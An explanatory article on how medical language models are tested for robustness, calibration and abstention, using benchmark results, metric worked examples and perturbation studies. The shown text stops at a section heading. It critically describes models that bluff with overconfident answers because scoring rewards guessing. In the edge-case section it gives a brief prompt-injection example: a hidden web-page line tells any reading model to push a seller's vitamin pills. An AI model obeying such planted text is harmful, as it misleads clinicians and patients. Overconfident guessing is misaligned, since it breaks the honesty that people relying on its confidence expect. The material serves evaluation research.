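# Robustness, Uncertainty and Error Detection in Medical Language Models

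## Medical language models and the ways they are tested

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. It counts as a medical language model whenever somebody uses it for a clinical or health task. This includes both a general chatbot such as ChatGPT when a patient asks it about a rash, and a specialised system that a company has trained further on medical text.

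Researchers give these models exam-style questions, mostly to measure what they know. Doctors use the models to suggest diagnoses, sort patients by urgency (triage), and draft visit notes and discharge summaries. Patients also ask them for advice. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of US physicians used AI for tasks such as following the medical literature and writing discharge notes, and 74% expected it to help with diagnosis.

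The best models now make almost no mistakes on clean exam questions. It is less clear how they behave when the input is unusual, incomplete, false or hostile, and whether anyone can tell when their answers are wrong.

### How a model produces an answer

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese press account of a study that Microsoft researchers published in October 2026, describes a patient who had been falling for months, had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily, and had lost teeth. The patient seldom ate fruit and had had a gastric bypass, an operation that limits how much food a person eats and absorbs. The diagnosis was scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C.

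Suppose a doctor types this history into a model and asks for the most likely diagnosis. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the pick is a token that marks the end. If x is the doctor's question and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

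P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Most current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a network design in which each position in the text can draw on all the earlier ones. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this suits medicine because the evidence for a diagnosis is often scattered across a long record, and a transformer can connect, for example, a bypass operation on the first page with loose teeth on the fifth.

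Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Early tokens also constrain later ones. Once an answer has begun with "The patient's neuropathy", the most probable continuation is an account of nerve disease. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to change direction, but they produce the reasoning in the same way. The probabilities are for text, so a probability of 0.7 for the token "scurvy" does not mean that the patient has a 70% chance of having scurvy, though the two numbers may be related.

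The training procedure does not check statements against the world. Sha and colleagues trace both the fluency and the unreliability of these models to this training, because it rewards probable text, and true text is often but not always probable. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that is fluent but false, or that the source does not support. A discharge summary contains a hallucination if it records a normal vitamin C level when nobody measured it, or if it states that the patient does not smoke when the record does not mention smoking, even if the patient happens not to smoke. Leaving the bypass out of the summary is an omission, a different error that can do as much harm.

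### The standard tests

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A typical item gives a vignette (a short written patient case), a question and a few possible answers. MedMCQA takes its questions from Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training. These questions are mostly shorter and depend more on recall. Both tests are easy to mark because a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the answer key.

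MedQA no longer separates the best systems. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Darwin, a model from the company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% on it in September 2026. Whatever a model scores, the test always lists the right answer among the options, so a model that picks scurvy from five options might not have suggested it without them.

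OpenAI's HealthBench marks free-text answers instead of multiple-choice ones. It has 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending in a user's question that the model has to answer. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. A response earns up to 10 points for each criterion it meets and loses points for advice that would mislead the user. For the patient with scurvy, a response might earn points for asking about diet and lose points for reassuring the patient that the bruises will pass. Another language model, GPT-4.1, does the marking, and each conversation gets a score between 0 and 1 that is only as reliable as GPT-4.1's marking.

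Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI followed in April 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work: consulting about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the marking rubric for each example. The team picked examples partly because they were hard for OpenAI's best models, so a model's score is a poor guide to how often it fails in everyday clinical work. OpenAI reports that its models outscore physicians on both benchmarks.

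### How capable current systems are

Medical exam questions present a patient's complaint, history and test results together. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, in a Reuters interview that KSL published as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. King's colleagues Nori, Daswani and others (2025) argue in an early version of their study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, that the exam format can overstate a model's competence because it hides habits such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately.

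Their alternative turns published case reports into dialogues. The system under test, or a human doctor, sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test was not part of the path to the diagnosis. A third model, the judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means roughly that the patient would get the same treatment as under the true diagnosis. For the 2025 version, physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight, none of which had leaked the diagnosis.

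Microsoft's own system is MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses tests that would tell them apart, and a third, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the work for consistency.

The final paper appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version tuned to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases, at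 less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

The 2025 version compared MAI-DxO only with doctors who could not look anything up. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this denied 21 generalists the textbooks and colleagues that modern practice depends on. The objection was partly right, since references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind. Nobody has tested MAI-DxO against a team of specialists, who would see such patients in a large hospital. The gap was smaller in a separate study that made such a comparison. 冯 (2026), in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, reports that MIRA, a system from Heidelberg University Hospital, averaged 87.8% on more than 500 emergency cases, against 78.1% for a panel of six physicians from different specialties. The cases differ, so the two gaps are not strictly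 comparable.

Current systems seem to diagnose written cases better than most individual doctors do. The study made this easier in one respect, because its gatekeeper answers in clinical language and never forgets, exaggerates or lies. It therefore tests reasoning from incomplete information, but not from false or garbled information. The accuracy figures also don't show whether MAI-DxO was less confident in the 17% of difficult cases that it got wrong. In the 2025 version, the panel committed to a diagnosis once its certainty passed a threshold, which suggests that many of its wrong answers were fairly confident. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* want standardised tests built around clinical tasks before hospitals deploy such systems, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence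 tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026).

### Three questions about one patient

One of the study's worked examples was the patient with scurvy. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests, and attributed the illness to a combination of factors, missing the cause. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bypass, diet and gums, ordered a vitamin C level, and confirmed scurvy. An accuracy score would show only one failure and one success, which is too little information for anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system.

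Robustness tests change the input and check whether the answer changes only when it should. The patient's daughter might type the history in a hurry, with spelling mistakes, and write "legs give out" where a doctor would write "weakness". These differences have no bearing on the disease, so the answer should stay the same. But if the vitamin C level came back normal, the system should no longer diagnose scurvy.

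*Does the model's confidence reveal a wrong answer?* GPT-5's mistaken explanation would have done little harm if the model had shown low confidence in it, because the doctor would have kept looking. Two properties of confidence matter here. Calibration means that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

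A person or a second system might find a model's error. A doctor who read GPT-5's explanation, for example, might notice that nerve disease does not make gums bleed. In MAI-DxO, the Dr. Challenger role performs a similar check. But all five roles run on the same underlying model, so if that model had never learned that bypass patients can develop scurvy, Dr. Challenger would lack that information too.

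A good result on one question does not guarantee good results on the others. A model can answer the clean version of a case correctly and the daughter's version incorrectly, with equal confidence, even when a nurse who has met the patient would see the mistake immediately.

### Edge cases and adversarial inputs

An edge case is a rare, atypical, incomplete or badly written input that arises in the ordinary course of care. Examples include scurvy after a bypass and a history that leaves out the operation because it was ten years ago. An adversarial input is designed to make the model fail. For example, a supplement seller might hide a line in a web page instructing any model that reads it to recommend the seller's vitamin pills, and a doctor's system might follow that line while looking up scurvy.

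Edge cases turn up at some rate in a given clinic, so a hospital can sample its own patients to estimate how often the model will fail. That estimate does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds one wording that works can use it every time. A model that answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly may still fail whenever that wording appears.

### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

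Suppose the record so far mentions only the falls, the weak legs and the bruises. Those findings fit a bleeding disorder, a blood cancer, nerve damage from alcohol and more than one vitamin deficiency, so even the best doctor would be unsure. This uncertainty is in the case, and the remedy is to learn more about the patient. The doctor can ask about diet and past operations, order a blood test, or treat the possibility that would be most dangerous to miss while waiting for the result.

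Now suppose the record is complete and the findings point to scurvy, but the reader has never learned what scurvy looks like. When the reader is a language model, this is uncertainty in the model. Further tests on the patient would help little, because the reader would not know how to interpret them. A doctor who notices such a gap in their knowledge looks it up or calls a specialist.

A rating of "60% confident" could come from either situation, so a doctor can't tell from it whether to order a blood test or phone for advice. Some evidence suggests that models handle both kinds of uncertainty badly. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive that he and his colleagues had seen models make recommendations for patients unlike any in their training with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case, but he gave no failure rate in the interview. In an April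 2026 study, Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 vignettes. The models were usually good at the final diagnosis but much weaker at the differential, the list of diseases a doctor considers while the findings still fit several. Twenty-nine vignettes is a small set, but the weakness appeared across models from several companies.

### What different kinds of study can show

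Mathematical proofs can show what a method for measuring confidence will achieve under certain assumptions, and sometimes that no method could do better. Experiments must test whether those assumptions hold in a clinic. When researchers alter a test case and keep everything else the same, they can attribute a consistent change in the answers to the alteration. This is the best design for finding out what causes a model to make mistakes, whether that is a spelling error, a missing fact or a user who insists on something false, but it does not estimate how often such inputs occur. A single successful attack shows that a failure is possible and roughly how much effort it takes to cause. Failed attacks, however many, do not rule out that a more skilled attacker would succeed.

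Researchers study confidence by comparing how well several methods separate right answers from wrong ones on the same questions, or by checking whether a model's stated percentages match its accuracy. Both kinds of result depend on the questions used and can change with a different mix of patients. Researchers test abstention by checking whether a model declines to answer, or asks for more information, when it should.

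Researchers usually study error detection by planting known mistakes in clinical text and counting how many a person or a model finds. This makes detection easy to score, but the planted mistakes may not resemble natural ones. Randomised studies with clinicians and patients show how people respond to a model's advice, mostly on written cases where nobody can come to harm. Only observation of systems in use covers real patients under ordinary conditions, but it often lacks a comparison group and does not count errors that nobody noticed.

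## How confidence is measured and why it can mislead

If a medical language model attached a trustworthy confidence to each answer, a doctor could check only the doubtful ones. The confidence may be a percentage the model states when asked, a figure computed from token probabilities, or the share of repeated answers that agree. The same scoring formulas apply to all three. For each answer, they use the confidence p, between 0 and 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

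### Calibration

Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every value of p. A test with a limited number of questions cannot check every value separately, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

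ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test for general models, therefore also reports the average of p − y, which is positive when a model is overconfident.

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right. Model A assigns 95% confidence to every answer, so all its answers fall in one bin and its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.90 − 0.95| = 0.05. Model B assigns 99% confidence to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54% to the other 200, of which 108 are right. Its confidence equals its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is 0.

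Model A gives all 1,000 of its answers 95% confidence, and 900 of them are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is fairly low, at 0.05, but because every answer has the same score, a doctor would have to read all 1,000 to find the 100 wrong ones. Relabelling every answer as 90% would reduce the ECE to 0 and leave the errors just as hard to find. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this case in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration is an inadequate test by itself.

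*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE) when accuracy is high, as it is on easier tests. A model that scores 98% on MedQA and assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of only 0.02.

Some real models come close to Model A. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Each model's three most frequent confidence values made up at least 78% of its responses.

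### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones, is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is easier to understand as a comparison of pairs. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

For Model A every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For Model B, a right answer has 99% confidence with probability 792/900 = 0.88, and a wrong answer has 54% with probability 92/100 = 0.92. The right answer has the higher confidence with probability 0.88 × 0.92, or about 0.81. Ties have probability 0.18 and count half, so the AUROC is 0.90.

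The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925, and Model B's is about 0.058. Of Model A's score, 0.0025 comes from reporting 95% confidence when its accuracy is 90%, and the remaining 0.09 comes from giving every answer the same confidence. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so scores from different tests are hard to compare. A model that gets 99% right and always reports 99% confidence scores about 0.01, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

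A risk-coverage curve is closer to what a hospital needs to know. It shows how a model performs when it answers only the questions on which it is most confident. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Model B's risk is 1% up to 80% coverage, then climbs to 6% at 90% coverage and 10% at full coverage. Model A's risk is 10% at every level of coverage, because its confidence does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

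| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.0925 | 0.058 |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 10% | 1% |

For finding errors, AUROC seems more useful than calibration, although *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC "less interpretable and less useful for deployment." A hospital with enough local cases whose answers are known can correct a model's percentages without changing their order, but no such correction would put Model A's answers in order. The paper has a point about thresholds, since a hospital can't tell from an AUROC of 0.90 at which percentage to stop trusting the model.

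A model can estimate its overall success rate accurately yet be poor at telling which problems it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One of these models chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

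Cautious wording does not reliably distinguish wrong answers from correct ones either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined the hedges that general models add without being asked and found that they distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge.

### When a model should answer

Let an error cost E and let deferring to a clinician cost D, in the same units. A right answer costs nothing. If the model answers with probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E, and if it defers, the cost is D. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × E < D, which rearranges to:

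p > 1 − D/E

A model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for deferring to the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is 20 times the penalty for deferring, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, credits error penalties of this kind to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on automatic recognition.

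With that ratio, Model B answers its 800 confident cases and makes 8 errors, which are as bad as 160 deferrals. It defers the other 200 cases, for a total of 360. Model A can only answer everything, which is as bad as 2,000 deferrals, or defer everything, which is 1,000. Its stated confidence of 95% falls exactly on the threshold, so anyone who believed it would think answering and deferring equally good, when answering is in fact twice as bad. A calibration gap of five points can therefore matter a great deal if it falls near the threshold.

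The ratio of 20 is only an illustration. The wrong cream for a mild rash does little harm and a missed internal bleed may be fatal, so one hospital needs several thresholds. D also covers everything that happens after deferral, including the chance that the clinician gets the case wrong. Suppose the clinician's time counts for one twentieth as much as an error, and the clinician would be wrong 10% of the time. Then D/E is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the threshold falls to 85%. On difficult cases like those in Microsoft's study, where generalists were wrong more often than the system, deferring to a generalist could be the worse choice even when the system's confidence is fairly low.

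### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none, so a model scores best by always answering. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to students bluffing on a school exam. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. MedQA also gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores and therefore, Kalai and colleagues argue, end up selecting models that guess.

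The *Nature* paper develops the same argument and compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were instructed always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore came from declining to answer, not from a lack of knowledge.

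Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A model should answer only if it is more than t confident. It receives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is 19 points at a 95% threshold. This is the same rule as above, since an error then scores 20 points less than a right answer, and declining scores 1 point less.

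Telling models the scoring rule was not enough to make them cautious. The *Nature* paper tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using questions from SimpleQA. Under terms equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Those models are no longer the strongest, and SimpleQA's questions are hard and not medical.

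The argument about incentives convincingly explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why their probabilities are wrong. A model could guess at every question and still accurately report 10% confidence when asked. GPT-5-mini's many refusals also suggest that developers can resist these incentives. Explaining the wrong probabilities requires looking at training.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

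Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by showing it pairs of answers and rewarding it for favouring the one that people prefer.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a base model gives one answer, counting all its wordings, a 70% probability on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Shifting some of that probability to other answers would improve the model's predictions of the training text, which training rewards. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They only conjecture that real training finds these adjustments, but more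 than 650 evaluations support the conjecture. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated.

Calibrated models still make errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate has a lower limit even if its training text is free of errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here m is the error rate when the model's own probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or false, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration. The error rate m is large for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. If the model is well calibrated, those errors would come with low confidence.

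Post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites reward models as one likely cause, because during post-training they often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

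In September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues measured the change most directly in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions and counted wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, while the post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. ECE rose by up to 15.5-fold, from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Accuracy also fell in all five pairs, by about 10 percentage points for that model, so the extra calibration error comes partly from lower accuracy and partly from higher confidence.

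Repeated sampling did not expose most of the confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced them, the same false answer recurred for about two thirds of those errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models and 0.51 in the post-trained ones.

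Their explanation concerns the loss function of a common post-training method, direct preference optimisation:

loss = −ln σ(β × Δ)

Δ is how much training has widened the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer (in log probability), β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart even when the model has no information about which is true. To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues capped Δ while training Mistral-7B. After eight passes through the data, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors and the uncapped version made 2,409. This only partly supports the explanation, because the capped version's ECE was still 0.332.

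All of this evidence comes from trivia questions, not medical ones, and from small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the systems that now score near 100% on MedQA. The direction of the error can also vary. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on school mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning, because the most common answer was nearly always right even though many individual attempts disagreed with it. A hospital therefore has to use its own cases to measure the gap between its model's confidence and accuracy, and cannot assume that the model is overconfident by any particular amount.

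### An average over one population

Calibration depends on the set of cases as well as the model, so a model that is well calibrated overall can be overconfident for a subgroup. Suppose that 20 of the 800 patients in Model B's 99% group had had a gastric bypass, and that 6 of the group's 8 errors were among them. The model would be right for only 70% of the bypass patients while reporting 99% confidence, and right for 99.7% of the other 780. Its ECE would still be 0, because the group's overall accuracy would be unchanged. Under the rule with a ratio of 20, answering for a bypass patient would do as much harm on average as six deferrals, but the model would never defer because its reported confidence is far above the threshold.

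A clinic for patients recovering from weight-loss surgery would see only the 70%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to tune or check a method and those it is applied to in practice. A different mix of patients can make a model's calibration fail even if the model itself hasn't changed. Standard conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, has a similar limit because its guarantee also holds only on average.

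A model that is calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated on a particular group of cases. Matta and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's wrong answers, where any confidence above zero is too high. This example proves little about practice because nobody can pick out the wrong answers in advance, but a hospital can identify patients by age, language, past operations or rare disease and check calibration separately for each group.

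Confidence scores can also contradict each other even when average calibration is good, because calibration tests compare the scores with outcomes and not with each other. Matta and colleagues gave a Qwen model two-step questions and measured its confidence by the agreement among 16 attempts. On 31% of the questions, confidence in the full answer was higher than confidence in the second step when the first was supplied. This is like giving 80% to "scurvy caused by a bypass" but 60% to "scurvy".

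### Bins and small samples

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence on 100 answers and gets 80 right, then reports 80% confidence on another 100 and gets 60 right. It is less accurate when it is more confident. The ECE is 0.20 if the two groups fall in separate bins, but 0 if one bin holds all 200 answers, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 70%. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that calibration within bins is in general a weaker requirement than true calibration.

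Small samples distort ECE in the other direction. In a bin of ten answers at 75% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model cannot get exactly 7.5 right. ECE averages the absolute sizes of these deviations, so they never cancel across bins. As *V-ECE* (2026) points out, the measured value is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100% and its answers are grouped into ten bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 answers in total and about 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.10 from 100 vignettes may thus be due entirely to chance.

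Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed this by simulation and found the distortion worst for perfectly calibrated models. The distortion also led to bad decisions when they used the standard ECE to choose among three correction methods for each of ten image-recognition models. They chose the best method only three times, compared with seven times using an improved version of ECE.

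They recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does the same, because equal-width bins leave the low-confidence range almost empty when a model usually reports high confidence. Equal-count bins work less well when a model repeats a few round numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives exactly 100% confidence for 68% of its answers, so these bins have to divide identical values arbitrarily.

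Changing the bins cannot make up for having too few cases in the group that matters. If the true accuracy for bypass patients is 94%, just below the 95% threshold, a hospital that checks 20 of them has a 29% chance of finding no errors.

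## Experiments that alter the question or the case

A model can get an exam question right by working through the case or by recognising a combination of words that usually goes with that answer, and its score is the same either way. Robustness tests can tell these apart by making a controlled change to the question, called a perturbation. Some perturbations affect only the exam format, such as the list of options. Others add problems that occur in clinics to the patient's story, such as typing errors, rambling or contradictions.

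### One question in four versions

In one MedQA question, a 50 kg man becomes short of breath after a ten-hour flight. His doctors suspect a blood clot in the lungs and start heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The task is to calculate the first dose, given that heparin spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight and that the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL. The answer is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. The other options are 3,000 units, 6,000 units, 30 units and "cannot be calculated".

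The answer should stay the same if the flight had lasted twelve hours, or if "1,500 units" had been fourth in the list instead of second, but it should change to 3,000 units if the man weighed 100 kg. A model that had only memorised the question would still answer 1,500. Both kinds of change are necessary because a model that never changed its answer would pass every test where the answer should stay the same.

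The weight change comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a question that would make a different option correct, and then to answer the new version. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, doubled the man's weight and answered 3,000 units. Six models made 900 attempts on 150 MedQA questions, and 25.3% were valid. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts and a version of DeepSeek R1 in 10.0%, although their exam accuracy was similar (87% and 82%). In most failures, the edit was plausible but left the correct answer the same. For instance, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman.

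These rates probably understate the models' knowledge. The target was the first option other than the model's own answer, and some targets are much harder to reach than others. Doubling a weight is easy, but turning one bowel disease into another may require changing several findings, which the study would have marked as too drastic. GPT-4o mini and MedGemma, two of the six models tested, judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked their verdicts. GPT-4o mini therefore judged many of its own attempts.

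A fourth version of the heparin question keeps the patient's details the same but replaces the answer option "1,500 units" with "None of the other answers". The correct dose is still 1,500 units, so "None of the other answers" is now the right choice.

### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that "none" was correct in 68. In March and April 2025, six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy was lower on the altered version by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, and by 26 to 38 for the other four.

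In October 2026, Du, Zhao and colleagues ran a larger version with 2,382 questions and 23 model configurations (*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*). The models had to choose an option immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 configurations.

| Model | Study | Original questions | "None" substituted | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6% | 83.8% | −8.8 |
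| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 95.6% | 79.4% | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Bedi and colleagues | 80.9% | 42.6% | −38.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Du and colleagues | 78.6% | 68.4% | −10.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | Du and colleagues | 82.3% | 65.9% | −16.4 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | Du and colleagues | 72.1% | 51.1% | −21.0 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because they require the same clinical reasoning. They take the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns of question and answer.

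### Whether the altered question is simply harder

The main objection is that the substitution may make a question harder for anyone, including doctors. One question had "Reassurance" as its right answer. A doctor who thinks reassurance is somewhat better than the alternatives can choose it without being sure. Once that option is replaced, the doctor needs firmer knowledge to decide whether the best remaining option is good enough to be correct. No doctors took Bedi and colleagues' test, so nobody knows how much of the drop comes from added difficulty.

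Faulty answer keys are another possible cause. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 substitutions, which suggests that "none" is often not clearly right even after the listed answer is removed. Du and colleagues used questions with a single accepted answer, a weaker safeguard than having a clinician read each altered version. Some exam questions are faulty before anyone alters them. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models, found 107 questions that every model got wrong. One depended on a missing figure, and another had garbled text in place of the right option.

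The substitution can also inflate a model's score. A model that always picked "none" would score 100% on Bedi and colleagues' altered questions. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found a mild case of this in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. Of 21 models, only MediPhi-Instruct did better on the altered exams than on the originals, gaining 3.8 points because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct". A fair test would also include questions where "none" is offered but wrong.

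The best model in that study, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77% to 47%, but this drop is weak evidence of pattern matching. The 47% is an average over three kinds of change, two of which require the model to list every correct answer or statement, with no partial credit. With five options there are 31 possible lists, so the chance of guessing right falls from 20% to about 3%. Lasik and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had seen the exam questions in training. They found few, and no fewer for the 2026 exams than for the 2015 exams, so memory of particular questions probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

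One reply to the objection is to use changes that cannot make a question harder. When Du and colleagues shuffled the options, the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B changed by less than one point, although 10% and 6% of their individual answers changed. These models evidently do not depend much on an option's place in the list. Splitting each question into a separate yes-or-no judgment for each option lowered accuracy by about 4 and 3 points, still much less than the 10 and 16 points lost after substitution.

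In practice, patients do not come with a list of five options that is guaranteed to include the right answer. A model that can only pick the best of the options it is given has a weakness that matters in a clinic, whether or not "pattern matching" is the right name for it. Tests of abstention measure whether models can decline to answer when no option is valid.

### Answering without the evidence

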